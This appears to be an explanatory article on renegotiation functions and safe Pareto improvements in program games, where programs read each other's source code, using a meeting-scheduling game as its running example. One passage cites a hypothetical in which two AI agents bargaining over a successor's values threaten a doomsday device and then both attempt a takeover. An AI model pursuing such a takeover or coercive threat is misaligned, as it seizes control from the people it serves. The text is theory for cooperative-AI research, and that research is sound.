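# Renegotiation functions: how programs can turn miscoordinated play into a Pareto improvement

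## Miscoordination between programs that can read each other

In game theory, a renegotiation function limits the damage when two bargainers make incompatible demands. It takes the outcome they would otherwise have reached and returns one that is at least as good for both. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) developed the idea for computer programs that can read each other's source code. They argued that self-interested players would choose to use programs that renegotiate in this way, and that this secures each player a certain minimum payoff.

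In the Scheduling Game, the running example, two people each have an AI assistant choose a time for their meeting. There are three slots, and the meeting happens only if both assistants pick the same one. Person 1 likes slot 1 best, person 2 likes slot 2 best, and both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet. In each cell below, person 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
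|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A change of outcome is a Pareto improvement if it leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. Moving from any mismatch to any of the three meetings is a Pareto improvement, and so is moving from slot 3 to slot 1, since player 1's payoff rises from 1 to 3 and player 2's stays at 1. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and the Pareto frontier is the set of efficient outcomes. It includes slots 1 and 2 but not slot 3. If the players can randomize jointly, it also includes a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which gives each player 2 on average.

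All three meetings are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. The game is a bargaining problem because the players rank the efficient equilibria differently. Suppose player 1 holds out for slot 1 and player 2 for slot 2. Each is doing their part in an efficient equilibrium, but not the same one, so they don't meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this miscoordination. The players also miscoordinate if each tries to oblige the other, with player 1 picking slot 2 and player 2 picking slot 1.

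### Choosing a program instead of an action

Being able to read the other side's code helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the DiGiovanni paper for a wider audience, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so players who can't read each other's code both defect and get 1 each.

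Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then picks an action. One such program, which game theorists now call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits the idea to McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004).

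A program game generalizes this arrangement. It is built on a base game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Scheduling Game. Player 1 submits a program $p_1$ and player 2 submits a program $p_2$. Each program is a function from the other player's program to an action, so the resulting pair of actions is $(p_1(p_2),\, p_2(p_1))$, and each player receives the base game's payoff for that pair.

The standard set-up makes some strong assumptions. The players submit their programs simultaneously and independently, without first seeing each other's program or treating their own choice as evidence about the other's. Both players know all the payoffs of the base game, and each program can read the other's exact source code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider exact source-code access a strong assumption because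 in most practical settings the parties have only partial access to each other. For example, someone may be able to query a deployed AI model without seeing its weights.

Finally, every program has to halt when it runs against any other. This restricts which programs are allowed, since two programs that each simulate the other before deciding would never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows a program that never halts to be counted as having played some fixed action, such as defecting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that avoid the problem by skipping the simulation with a small probability and simply acting. The chain of simulations between two such programs is sure to end eventually (after 20 steps on average, if the probability is 5%). DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that all programs halt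 against each other and don't address how this is achieved.

CliqueBot's approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma does not carry over to the Scheduling Game. It works only if both players submit the same text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is fairly clear what that text should make the players do, but in the Scheduling Game player 1 would like both to copy a text that leads to slot 1, and player 2 a text that leads to slot 2. Readable code gives the players many equilibria but no way to choose among them. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes general theorems about program games, which show that players can reach any feasible pair of payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets at least what they could have guaranteed for themselves alone. A player in the Scheduling Game cannot guarantee even a payoff of 1, so meeting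 in any of the three slots qualifies, as does any lottery over those meetings.

### Best responses to beliefs that may be wrong

Most work on program games studies their Nash equilibria, but assuming Nash equilibrium rules out miscoordination, which is by definition a combination of strategies that is not an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's program is a best response to the program the other actually submitted, and a player who knew that the other had submitted "always slot 2" would go along with slot 2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also cites a more general worry that game theorists developed the concept of Nash equilibrium without mutually transparent players in mind, and that it may matter less for AI agents that can read each other's code.

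DiGiovanni and colleagues use subjective equilibrium instead. Write $\beta_i$ for player $i$'s beliefs, a probability distribution over the programs that the other player $j$ might submit. Write $P_i$ for the set of programs open to player $i$, and $U_i$ for the payoff that player $i$ receives from a pair of programs. A pair of programs $(p_1^*, p_2^*)$, together with the beliefs $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$, is a subjective equilibrium if for each player

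$$p_i^* \in \arg\max_{p_i \in P_i} \; \mathbb{E}_{p_j \sim \beta_i}\big[\,U_i(p_i, p_j)\,\big].$$

Under this definition, each player submits a program that does best on average against the programs they expect to face. The players' expectations need not be accurate or consistent with each other.

This standard is very permissive, because nearly any program is optimal under suitable beliefs. Showing that players use a given program in some subjective equilibrium would therefore mean little. For this reason, DiGiovanni and colleagues instead fix some conditions on beliefs and try to show that, whatever program a player had in mind, the player likes a certain modified version of it at least as much under any beliefs that meet those conditions. The value of such a result depends on how plausible the conditions are.

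### How two sensible players miss each other

Three simple programs are enough to show how the Scheduling Game goes wrong. *Demand* always plays the player's own favourite slot. *Yield* always plays the other player's favourite. *Conditional* gives way if the other program's text is exactly that of Demand, and otherwise plays the player's own favourite. Running the programs against each other gives these payoffs:

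| | Player 2: Demand | Player 2: Conditional | Player 2: Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Demand** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1: Conditional** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1: Yield** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each of the three programs gets nothing against a copy of itself, so two players who think alike will fail to coordinate whichever one they choose. Conditional gets 3 against a program that yields and avoids a clash with one that demands, but two Conditional programs clash because neither finds in the other the text that would make it yield.

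Player 1 may well expect player 2 to submit Conditional, because it looks clever. Suppose player 1 assigns probability $q$ to this and $1-q$ to player 2 submitting Demand. Then Demand earns player 1 an expected $3q$, Yield earns 1 for certain, and Conditional earns an expected $1-q$. No program except Demand can earn player 1 more than 1, because player 2's Conditional gives up slot 2 only when it finds the exact text of Demand, so any other program faces slot 2 whichever of the two programs player 2 submits. Demand is therefore player 1's best program whenever $q$ exceeds one third. DiGiovanni and colleagues give no figure in their version of the example and require only that each player think Conditional "sufficiently likely".

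One third is a fairly low threshold. With $q = 0.4$, Player 1 thinks it more likely than not that the meeting will fall through, but still does better by demanding, with an expected payoff of 1.2 against the certain 1 from yielding. If Player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, both submit Demand and get 0. Neither miscalculated, and neither held an absurd belief, since each gave a 60% chance to exactly what the other did. Allowing for some chance that the other player submits plain Yield only lowers the threshold further.

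The worse it is to miscoordinate, the more confident a player must be that the other will yield before it makes sense to hold out. In Chicken, the standard example, two drivers head toward each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Without programs, a driver should dare (drive straight) only if the chance that the other swerves is above five sixths. Both drivers can be that confident because, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, each may simply expect the equilibrium they prefer.

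Programs that can read each other may still make incompatible demands, because a program that backs down from a clash can be exploited. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where DiGiovanni and his co-authors did their work, gives an example. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but neither can verify what the other has done until after a delay. Both may lock in the demand before they find out that the two add up to 120%. Each could instead have promised to drop the demand on discovering a conflict. But an opponent who can see that promise has good reason to demand a lot, and a system that foresees this has a reason to make its own demand unconditional. In the table above, Conditional likewise backs down when it meets Demand, and the player who submitted Demand gets 3.

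### Improvements that hold whatever the players would have done

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed a remedy that does not depend on settling whose expectations are right. A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change to all players' strategies that leaves no player worse off than under the original strategies, whatever those were. It must also make someone strictly better off for at least some original strategies. In their paper, players instruct representatives to play a substitute game instead of the real one. DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the term to any transformation of the players' programs that meets the condition.

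The condition is demanding because it must hold "whatever those original strategies were". Suppose both players in the Scheduling Game agreed to replace their programs with "always slot 3". If they would otherwise both have submitted Demand, the replacement raises each player's payoff from 0 to 1. But if player 2 would have submitted Conditional against player 1's Demand, they would have met in slot 1, so with the replacement player 1 loses two points and player 2 gains nothing. The replacement is therefore not an SPI. A change that qualifies has to get the players to meet when the original programs would not have met, without leaving either player worse off when they would have.

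## The renegotiation function and the program that applies it

A program can meet this requirement by working out what the original programs would have done and changing the outcome only if the players would have miscoordinated. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct SPIs this way. They use a renegotiation function, which takes the outcome the players would have reached by default and returns the outcome they will play instead.

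Write $a = (a_1, a_2)$ for an action profile, which lists one action for each player, and $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s payoff from it. A function $\mathrm{rn}$ from action profiles to action profiles is a renegotiation function if

$$u_i(\mathrm{rn}(a)) \ge u_i(a) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and every player } i, \text{ and}$$

$$u_i(\mathrm{rn}(a)) > u_i(a) \quad \text{for at least one } a \text{ and at least one player } i.$$

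The definition requires that the function never leave a player worse off and that it make at least one player better off in some outcome. For the Scheduling Game, DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest a function that maps each of the six possible mismatches to a meeting in slot 3 and leaves the three meetings unchanged. This function satisfies the definition because a mismatch is worth 0 to both players and a meeting in slot 3 is worth 1 to both.

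The condition that nobody loses rules out "always slot 3". It also protects a player who was going to win the bargain. If the default outcome is Pareto-efficient, any change that helps one player hurts the other, so the function has to leave both payoffs unchanged. Player 1 can still hold out for slot 1 and, if player 2 gives way, get the full payoff of 3.

Without the condition that somebody sometimes gains, a function that returned every outcome unchanged would count as a renegotiation function. But this condition is easy to satisfy. A function that sends (slot 1, slot 3) to a meeting in slot 3 and leaves every other outcome unchanged meets the definition, but it doesn't help two players who each demand their favourite slot, because they end up at (slot 1, slot 2). A function's usefulness depends on which outcomes it improves and how likely the players are to reach them.

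### What the definition leaves open

A renegotiation function doesn't have to reach the Pareto frontier. For example, the slot 3 function turns a missed meeting into payoffs of (1, 1), which are still inefficient.

Renegotiation functions differ in how much of the cost of conflict they avoid. Two countries on the brink of war over a territory could avoid the whole cost of fighting by holding a lottery for it, with each country's chance of getting the territory set to its chance of winning the war. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example at the other extreme. Two AI agents, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a successor system. A demands a 50% share for its own values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Under the proposed improvement, both attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. This is still a violent conflict,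 but both agents prefer it to the default.

The definition doesn't require fairness either. A function that sends every mismatch to slot 1 qualifies, although player 1 gains 3 from it and player 2 gains only 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the slot 3 function "fair enough" for both players to be willing to use it, but this is a guess about what each player would accept.

A game usually has many renegotiation functions. In the Scheduling Game, even without lotteries, each of the six mismatches can stay a mismatch or become any of the three meetings. A meeting in slot 3 can stay where it is or move to slot 1 or slot 2, while meetings in slots 1 and 2 can't move. That makes $4^6 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ combinations, and all but the one that changes nothing satisfy the definition.

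There are so many partly because a renegotiation function can treat each outcome separately, which earlier kinds of SPI mostly cannot do. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil, and each can send its army to claim it. If both do, they fight a war and get −3 each. To avoid this, both governments can tell their representatives to leave the army at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives then face a game with the same structure, so they should make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

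This argument needs assumptions about how the representatives behave, in particular that they play games with the same structure in the same way. A renegotiation function can also replace a war with a harmless clash, but without that assumption. The programs calculate what would have happened in the original game and then improve on that outcome.

Preserving the game's structure also limits what is possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that ordinary Chicken has no SPI of the structure-preserving kind they study, even if the drivers can pay each other, but it can have one if an outsider will bet on the result. A renegotiation function for Chicken is easy to find. It replaces the crash, where each driver gets −9, with the outcome in which both swerve and each gets 3, and it leaves the other outcomes unchanged. However, a driver who expects this has less reason to swerve.

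### The program, step by step

To put a renegotiation function into practice, each player submits a renegotiation program. It contains a default program, which is the one the player would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function. A fixed routine, Algorithm 1 in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper, combines the two. Suppose player 1's program has default $p_1^{\text{def}}$ and function $\mathrm{rn}^1$. Against player 2's program $p_2$, it does the following:

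1. Check whether $p_2$ is also a renegotiation program, whatever its default program and renegotiation function. If it isn't, run $p_1^{\text{def}}$ on $p_2$, play the action that comes out, and stop.
2. If it is, take out both default programs and run them on each other. This gives the default outcome $\hat{a} = \big(p_1^{\text{def}}(p_2^{\text{def}}),\, p_2^{\text{def}}(p_1^{\text{def}})\big)$.
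3. Apply both players' functions to the default outcome and compare $\mathrm{rn}^1(\hat{a})$ with $\mathrm{rn}^2(\hat{a})$.
4. If they are the same, play player 1's part of that outcome.
5. If they differ, play player 1's part of $\hat{a}$.

Player 2's program does the same with the roles reversed.

The check in step 1 is looser than CliqueBot's, since two renegotiation programs can recognize each other even if their defaults and renegotiation functions differ. This matters in a bargaining problem, where the players may want very different things from their default programs.

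Step 2 runs the default programs on each other, not on the full renegotiation programs. Suppose player 1's default is Demand and player 2's is Conditional, which gives way only if the other program's text is exactly Demand's. If Conditional read player 1's full program, it would find a longer text and choose slot 2. Because the routine extracts both defaults first, Conditional reads Demand and gives way, just as it would have without renegotiation.

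In step 3, the two functions need to agree only on the outcome the defaults produce. Suppose both functions map (slot 1, slot 2) to slot 3 but differ on (slot 2, slot 1), the outcome in which each player tries to oblige the other. If both defaults are Demand, they produce (slot 1, slot 2), so this difference has no effect.

Each program has the text of both programs and performs the same calculation on them, so both arrive at the same outcome and each plays its own action in that outcome. Despite the name "renegotiation", the programs send no messages while they run, and they don't play the default outcome and then take it back.

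Economists mostly use "renegotiation" for the risk that people will abandon an agreement partway through. For example, a threat to punish cheating loses its force if the punishment would hurt both sides and they could agree to skip it. *Renegotiation-Safe Protocols* (Pass and shelat, 2011) uses the term in this sense and traces the tradition to Farrell in 1983. In its model, a player whose turn it is can propose new strategies for everyone for the rest of the game, and a good strategy is one that no lasting proposal of this kind would upset. In a program game, by contrast, the players write the renegotiation into their programs at the start, and the programs carry it out as written.

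### Why the definition is not circular

Step 1 may look circular, because player 1's program must check whether player 2's program is a renegotiation program, and the definition of a renegotiation program includes step 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond that the definition for one player refers only to the other player's set of programs. This doesn't fully remove the circularity, because the definition for player 2 refers back to player 1's set.

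The loop is harmless if step 1 only checks text. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, a standard assumption of program games is that players can verify from a program's text whether it follows some template. Here the template is the routine above with two blanks, one for the default program and one for the renegotiation function. One program can compare the other's text with this template without running it, so the check doesn't require first working out how the other program would evaluate the first one's text.

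Two renegotiation programs also don't simulate each other forever, because step 2 runs only the default programs, which are assumed to halt against each other. A default program must come from the player's original set of programs and can't be a renegotiation program with the same function, so a renegotiation program can't contain itself as its default.

### Three runs from the same clash

Suppose both players have Demand as their default program. The default outcome is (slot 1, slot 2), and each player would get 0.

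If both players use the slot 3 function, their programs recognize each other and calculate that the defaults would clash. Both functions map this clash to a meeting in slot 3. Since the results match, both programs play slot 3, and the players meet and get 1 each.

Now suppose that player 1's function maps the clash to slot 1 and player 2's maps it to slot 2. Both are valid renegotiation functions, and both players would prefer either meeting to none. The programs again recognize each other and find the same default outcome, but the two functions give different results, so player 1's program falls back on slot 1 and player 2's on slot 2. The players don't meet, and each gets 0.

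In the last run, player 1 submits a renegotiation program with the slot 3 function, but player 2 submits plain Demand. Player 1's program finds that player 2's program doesn't fit the template, so it runs its own default and plays slot 1. Player 2's program plays slot 2, and each player gets 0. Player 1 would have got the same by submitting plain Demand.

However, a player can lose by being the only one who renegotiates. Suppose player 2 had submitted plain Conditional instead. Against plain Demand, Conditional gives way and player 1 gets 3. Against a renegotiation program that has Demand as its default, Conditional doesn't find the text it checks for, so it plays slot 2. Player 1's program still plays slot 1, and both players get 0. Player 1 has therefore lost three points by wrapping Demand in a renegotiation program. DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption about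 players' beliefs, and their argument that players have an incentive to renegotiate depends on this assumption.

### When both players use the same function

If both players wrap their programs with the same renegotiation function, neither can do worse than with the original programs. This is Proposition 1 of DiGiovanni and colleagues. Formally, for a fixed renegotiation function $\mathrm{rn}$ and any program $p_i$, let $f_i(p_i)$ be the renegotiation program with default $p_i$ and function $\mathrm{rn}$. Then the transformation $f$, which maps each pair $(p_1, p_2)$ to $(f_1(p_1), f_2(p_2))$, is an SPI.

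The proof follows the routine. Take any pair of original programs $p = (p_1, p_2)$, and let $a(p)$ be the action profile they produce against each other. Once both players have wrapped their programs, each program recognizes the other, so both go on to step 2. The default outcome they calculate there is $a(p)$, exactly what the players would have got without wrapping. Both programs then apply the same function to it, so the results are bound to match, and the players end up at $\mathrm{rn}(a(p))$. Since $\mathrm{rn}$ never lowers anyone's payoff, it follows that for each player $i$

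$$U_i(f(p)) = u_i(\mathrm{rn}(a(p))) \ge u_i(a(p)) = U_i(p).$$

An SPI must also make someone strictly better off for at least one pair of original programs. By definition, $\mathrm{rn}$ raises some player's payoff at some action profile $a^*$. If player 1's original program always plays $a_1^*$ and player 2's always plays $a_2^*$, the default outcome is $a^*$ and that player gains. This completes the proof, provided that such programs are available to the players. DiGiovanni and colleagues treat the proposition as immediate from the definitions and don't state this condition, which would matter only if no pair of original programs could reach an outcome that the function improves.

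If both players wrap their programs (Demand, Conditional or Yield) with the slot 3 function, each gets 1 instead of 0 in the three pairings that used to end in a mismatch. The payoffs of the other six pairings don't change.

A wrapped program also makes the same demands as the original. In DiGiovanni's example with the doomsday device, A demands 50% and B demands 80% whether or not the other side has a renegotiation program. Wrapping changes only what happens after the demands clash. DiGiovanni calls this demand preservation. Wrapping a given program therefore doesn't concede more to the other side or make a clash more likely by raising demands.

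Proposition 1 compares each pair of programs with the wrapped version of the same pair. It doesn't cover what happens if players choose different defaults because they expect renegotiation to soften the consequences. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

In the Scheduling Game, the effect can be large. Suppose player 1 again assigns probability $q$ to player 2 choosing Conditional and $1-q$ to player 2 choosing Demand, but is now sure both players will wrap their programs with the slot 3 function. Demand as a default gives player 1 an expected payoff of $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$, because a clash now gives a payoff of 1. Yield and Conditional each give 1. Demand is therefore better than both for any $q$ above zero, whereas without renegotiation $q$ had to be above one third.

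This can leave a player worse off than if renegotiation had never been possible. Suppose player 1 demands slot 1 whether or not renegotiation is possible, while player 2 yields if it isn't and holds out for slot 2 if it is. With renegotiation, the players meet in slot 3 instead of slot 1, and player 1's payoff is 1 instead of 3. In a program game, both players submit their programs at the same time, so player 2 can't see player 1's program before deciding to hold out. But player 2 might still hold out because they expect player 1 to renegotiate.

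### The coordination problem, one level up

Proposition 1 holds for any renegotiation function, so it doesn't help the players choose one. But the programs will improve on a default outcome only if both functions map it to the same outcome. In the run where one function mapped the default to slot 1 and the other mapped it to slot 2, the players failed to meet even though each was ready to accept an improvement.

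Suppose again that both players have Demand as their default, and that each now picks the slot that their function maps the clash to. If they pick the same slot, they meet there. If they pick different slots, their programs fall back on the clash and both players get 0. These payoffs are identical to those of the Scheduling Game, so the players face the original problem again.

The beliefs that justify holding out for a favourite slot can also justify holding out for a favourite function. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2's function points to slot 1 with probability $r$ and to slot 3 otherwise. Player 1 then expects to earn $3r$ by pointing to slot 1 and $1-r$ by pointing to slot 3, so insisting on slot 1 is better whenever $r$ is above one quarter. If player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, the functions won't match.

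Players may have several SPIs available, prefer different ones, and fail to benefit from any because they can't agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. It affects SPIs in general, not just those that use renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that part of the initial bargaining problem comes back at this stage.

If each player wraps the default they would have used anyway, failing to agree on a function leaves them no worse off than having no functions, because their programs then play the default outcome. Renegotiation therefore gives them a second chance to coordinate, but they can fail for the same reasons as the first time.

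Choosing an SPI is harder in some games than in others. There is no real bargaining to do when both players have the same favourite SPI, or when one player has nothing to gain from any available SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld used randomly generated two-player games to compare how often this happens for several kinds of SPI. They treated the choice of an SPI as a bargaining problem in which the players fall back on the original game if they can't agree. For games that required real bargaining, they also measured each player's gain under the other player's favourite SPI as a share of the most that player could gain from any SPI.

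Changing the representatives' goals, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed, tended to produce easier bargaining problems than the other methods. Allowing the players to pay each other tended to make the problems harder. Payments increase what SPIs can achieve, but they also let the players shift gains between them, which gives them more to disagree about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld didn't test renegotiation functions. These may well be among the harder cases, since they can map each outcome to any improvement on it, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

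Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggested that a player could be very compliant about the choice of SPI. As DiGiovanni and colleagues describe it, the compliant player accepts whatever SPI the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In the Scheduling Game, if player 2's function insisted on slot 2, a compliant player 1 would get 1 instead of 0. But compliance has the same weakness as Yield. If player 2 expects player 1 to comply, player 2 has an incentive to insist on slot 2, and if both players wait to comply, neither proposes an SPI. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead let each program accept a set of outcomes, so the players only need their sets to overlap.

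## Whether a player gains by being willing to renegotiate

If both players wrap their programs with the same renegotiation function, neither ends up worse off than with the original programs. But each player chooses a program without knowing what the other will submit, and may have good reason to keep the original. If a country will always accept a lottery in place of a war, its neighbours could become more willing to make claims on it. DiGiovanni and colleagues recognize that players might reject an improvement because they fear losing bargaining power, but argue that, under a condition on beliefs, wrapping a program never lowers the payoff a player expects from it.

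### The no-punishment assumption

The condition is their Assumption 4. It concerns pairs of programs that don't renegotiate with each other, either because one of them isn't a renegotiation program or because the two functions give different results for the default outcome. Take any renegotiation program $p_1$ with default $p_1^{\text{def}}$, and any program $p_2$ that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit and that doesn't renegotiate with $p_1$. The assumption has two parts:

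1. $p_2(p_1) = p_2(p_1^{\text{def}})$. Player 2's program plays the same action against player 1's wrapped program as it would against the plain default.
2. If $p_2$ is a renegotiation program, and $p_1^{\text{def}}$ is optimal under player 1's beliefs, then $p_1^{\text{def}}(p_2) = p_1^{\text{def}}(p_2^{\text{def}})$. Player 1's default plays the same action whether it reads player 2's full program or only the default inside it.

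The same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed. Part 1 is a real restriction only if player 2 submits a plain program. If player 2 instead submits a renegotiation program whose function doesn't match, the routine makes it play $p_2^{\text{def}}(p_1^{\text{def}})$ whether or not player 1 has wrapped the default.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call the assumption mild. They find it implausible that player 2 would treat player 1's wrapped program differently from the plain default, because the wrapped program generally treats player 2 just as the default would when the two players' programs don't renegotiate with each other. *Punishment* here means any less favourable response to the wrapped program, whether or not player 2 intends it as a penalty.

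### Proposition 2 and its proof

Proposition 2 concerns a larger program game, in which players can submit either their original programs or renegotiation programs. It applies to any subjective equilibrium of this game in which at least one player submits an original program. For any renegotiation function $\mathrm{rn}$, wrapping each original program with $\mathrm{rn}$ and leaving the other programs unchanged gives another subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, provided those beliefs satisfy Assumption 4.

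The proof compares player 1's payoff with and without the wrapper against each program that player 2 might submit. Write $d$ for player 1's plain program, $w$ for its wrapped version, and $e$ for the default inside player 2's program if it has one. The programs then play these actions:

| Player 2's program $p_2$ | If player 1 submits $d$ | If player 1 submits $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain program | $d(p_2),\; p_2(d)$ | $d(p_2),\; p_2(w)$ |
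| Renegotiation program, functions differ | $d(p_2),\; e(d)$ | $d(e),\; e(d)$ |
| Renegotiation program, functions match | $d(p_2),\; e(d)$ | $\mathrm{rn}\big(d(e),\, e(d)\big)$ |

Against a plain program $p_2$, the wrapper $w$ runs $d$, so player 1's action doesn't change. By part 1 of the assumption, $p_2(w) = p_2(d)$, so player 2's action doesn't change either. Player 1 therefore gets the same payoff.

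If both programs renegotiate but their functions differ, both fall back on the default outcome. Player 2 plays $e(d)$ with or without player 1's wrapper. Player 1 plays $d(e)$ with the wrapper and $d(p_2)$ without it. These are equal by part 2, so the payoff is again the same.

If the functions match, the players get $\mathrm{rn}(d(e), e(d))$, which is at least as good for player 1 as $(d(e), e(d))$. By part 2, player 1 would have got the latter outcome with $d$. The wrapper therefore never leaves player 1 worse off against any program that player 1 considers possible, so it can't lower player 1's expected payoff, whatever probabilities player 1 assigns to those programs. The same cases cover games with more players, but then everyone gets the default outcome if even one player doesn't renegotiate.

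DiGiovanni and colleagues state part 2 of the assumption only for programs that don't renegotiate with each other, but the proof of the last case also uses it for programs that do. This matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma if player 1 is sure that player 2 will submit a wrapped version of "always cooperate". One optimal program for player 1 is "defect if the other program is a renegotiation program, otherwise cooperate", which earns 3. If player 1 wraps it, the routine runs the two defaults on each other. Player 2's default is not a renegotiation program, so both cooperate and player 1 gets only 2.

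Assumption 4 as written doesn't exclude this case. Mutual cooperation is efficient, so every renegotiation function leaves it unchanged, and the two programs count as having agreed. Extending part 2 to all pairs of programs excludes the case and seems to be within the spirit of the assumption.

### A weak preference, for any function

Proposition 2 starts from a plain program that is already optimal among all available programs, including wrapped ones. Under Assumption 4, the wrapped version can therefore only tie with it. If player 1 saw any chance that the wrapper would raise their payoff, the wrapped version would be strictly better and the plain one wouldn't be optimal. So player 1 must see no such chance, and is indifferent between the two.

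DiGiovanni and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule to conclude that players will renegotiate. They assume that a player whose expected payoff is the same either way chooses the renegotiation program, since people plausibly prefer strategies that leave more opportunities to coordinate. This is reasonable if the renegotiation program has no drawbacks. But a player who expects no benefit from it would reject it over even a small drawback, such as the work of checking the code or a slight risk of punishment.

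The proposition also holds for any renegotiation function, so it doesn't determine which function the players will use. Suppose Player 1 is sure that Player 2 will submit Demand wrapped with a function that maps a clash to Player 1's favourite slot, and Player 2 has the matching belief about Player 1. Each then does best with a function that maps the clash to their own favourite slot. These beliefs satisfy Assumption 4, but the two functions don't match, so both players get 0.

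### The program that checks for an exact text

The assumption fails in DiGiovanni and colleagues' own example of miscoordination, where each player thinks the other is likely to submit Conditional. This program yields only to the exact text of Demand ("always slot 1", in player 1's case). Player 2's Conditional therefore plays slot 1 against plain Demand but slot 2 against the wrapped version, and part 1 rules out this difference.

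If player 1 believes the other player will submit plain Conditional with probability $q$ and plain Demand with probability $1-q$, player 1 expects $3q$ from plain Demand. Wrapped Demand earns nothing against either program. The wrapper therefore makes player 1 strictly worse off for any $q$ above zero, and Proposition 2 doesn't apply to the beliefs that explained why the players miscoordinated.

CliqueBot, the best-known program in this literature, causes the same problem. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 submits CliqueBot inside a renegotiation wrapper and player 2 submits plain CliqueBot. Player 2's program defects because player 1's text differs from its own. Player 1's wrapper runs its default, CliqueBot, because player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, and the default cooperates because player 2's text matches its own. Player 1 gets 0 instead of the 2 that plain CliqueBot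 would have earned. Player 2 may not have intended to punish anyone, since any program that compares whole texts will react to a wrapper.

The Scheduling Game example is easy to repair. Conditional could yield both to "always slot 1" and to any renegotiation program with "always slot 1" as its default, so that it treats the plain and wrapped versions alike. Demand would still be player 1's best program without renegotiation whenever $q$ is above one third, so the players can still miscoordinate under beliefs that satisfy the assumption. However, whoever writes the repaired Conditional has to know about renegotiation programs and choose to have it check their defaults.

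Without that guarantee, player 1 has to weigh the risks. Suppose player 1 plans to use Demand and might wrap it with the slot 3 function. Wrapping lowers player 1's payoff by 3 if player 2 submits the exact-text version of Conditional, and raises it by 1 if player 2's program also demands and renegotiates the clash to slot 3. Wrapping is therefore worthwhile only if player 1 thinks the second case is more than three times as likely as the first. For example, if player 1 thinks the first case has a 10% chance, the second must have more than a 30% chance.

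An opponent might also punish renegotiation on purpose. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni argues that this would usually be pointless. An opponent might bargain harder against a player who renegotiates because a clash with that player is less harmful. But if the player offers the less harmful outcome only to opponents who don't bargain harder against renegotiators, an opponent who did so would lose access to that outcome, and with it the reason to bargain harder.

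DiGiovanni also reports an objection he credits to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden. The argument assumes that players use detailed information about each other when they set their demands. A player who worries that this would make them exploitable might rely on cruder information, such as whether the other player uses SPIs at all. For example, player 2 might take a renegotiation program as a sign of a soft opponent and insist on slot 2 whenever player 1 uses one. If player 1's default is Demand, both get 0, so player 2 has made a mistake. But Assumption 4 requires player 1 to be certain that player 2 won't make this mistake.

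### A safety net can change the demands

Moral hazard remains even if nobody punishes renegotiation, and it can take effect even if player 1 is unsure that player 2 will renegotiate. Suppose player 1 assigns probability 0.2 to player 2 submitting Conditional and 0.8 to Demand. Conditional is now the repaired version, so wrapping does no harm in itself. Without renegotiation, Demand earns player 1 an expected 0.6 and Yield earns 1 for certain, so player 1 yields. If player 2 has submitted Demand, they meet in slot 2 and the payoffs are (1, 3).

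Now let renegotiation become possible, and suppose player 1 thinks that an opponent who demands will, with probability $r$, also be willing to renegotiate a clash to slot 3. Player 1's expected payoff from Demand, wrapped with the slot 3 function, is

$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times r \times 1 = 0.6 + 0.8r.$$

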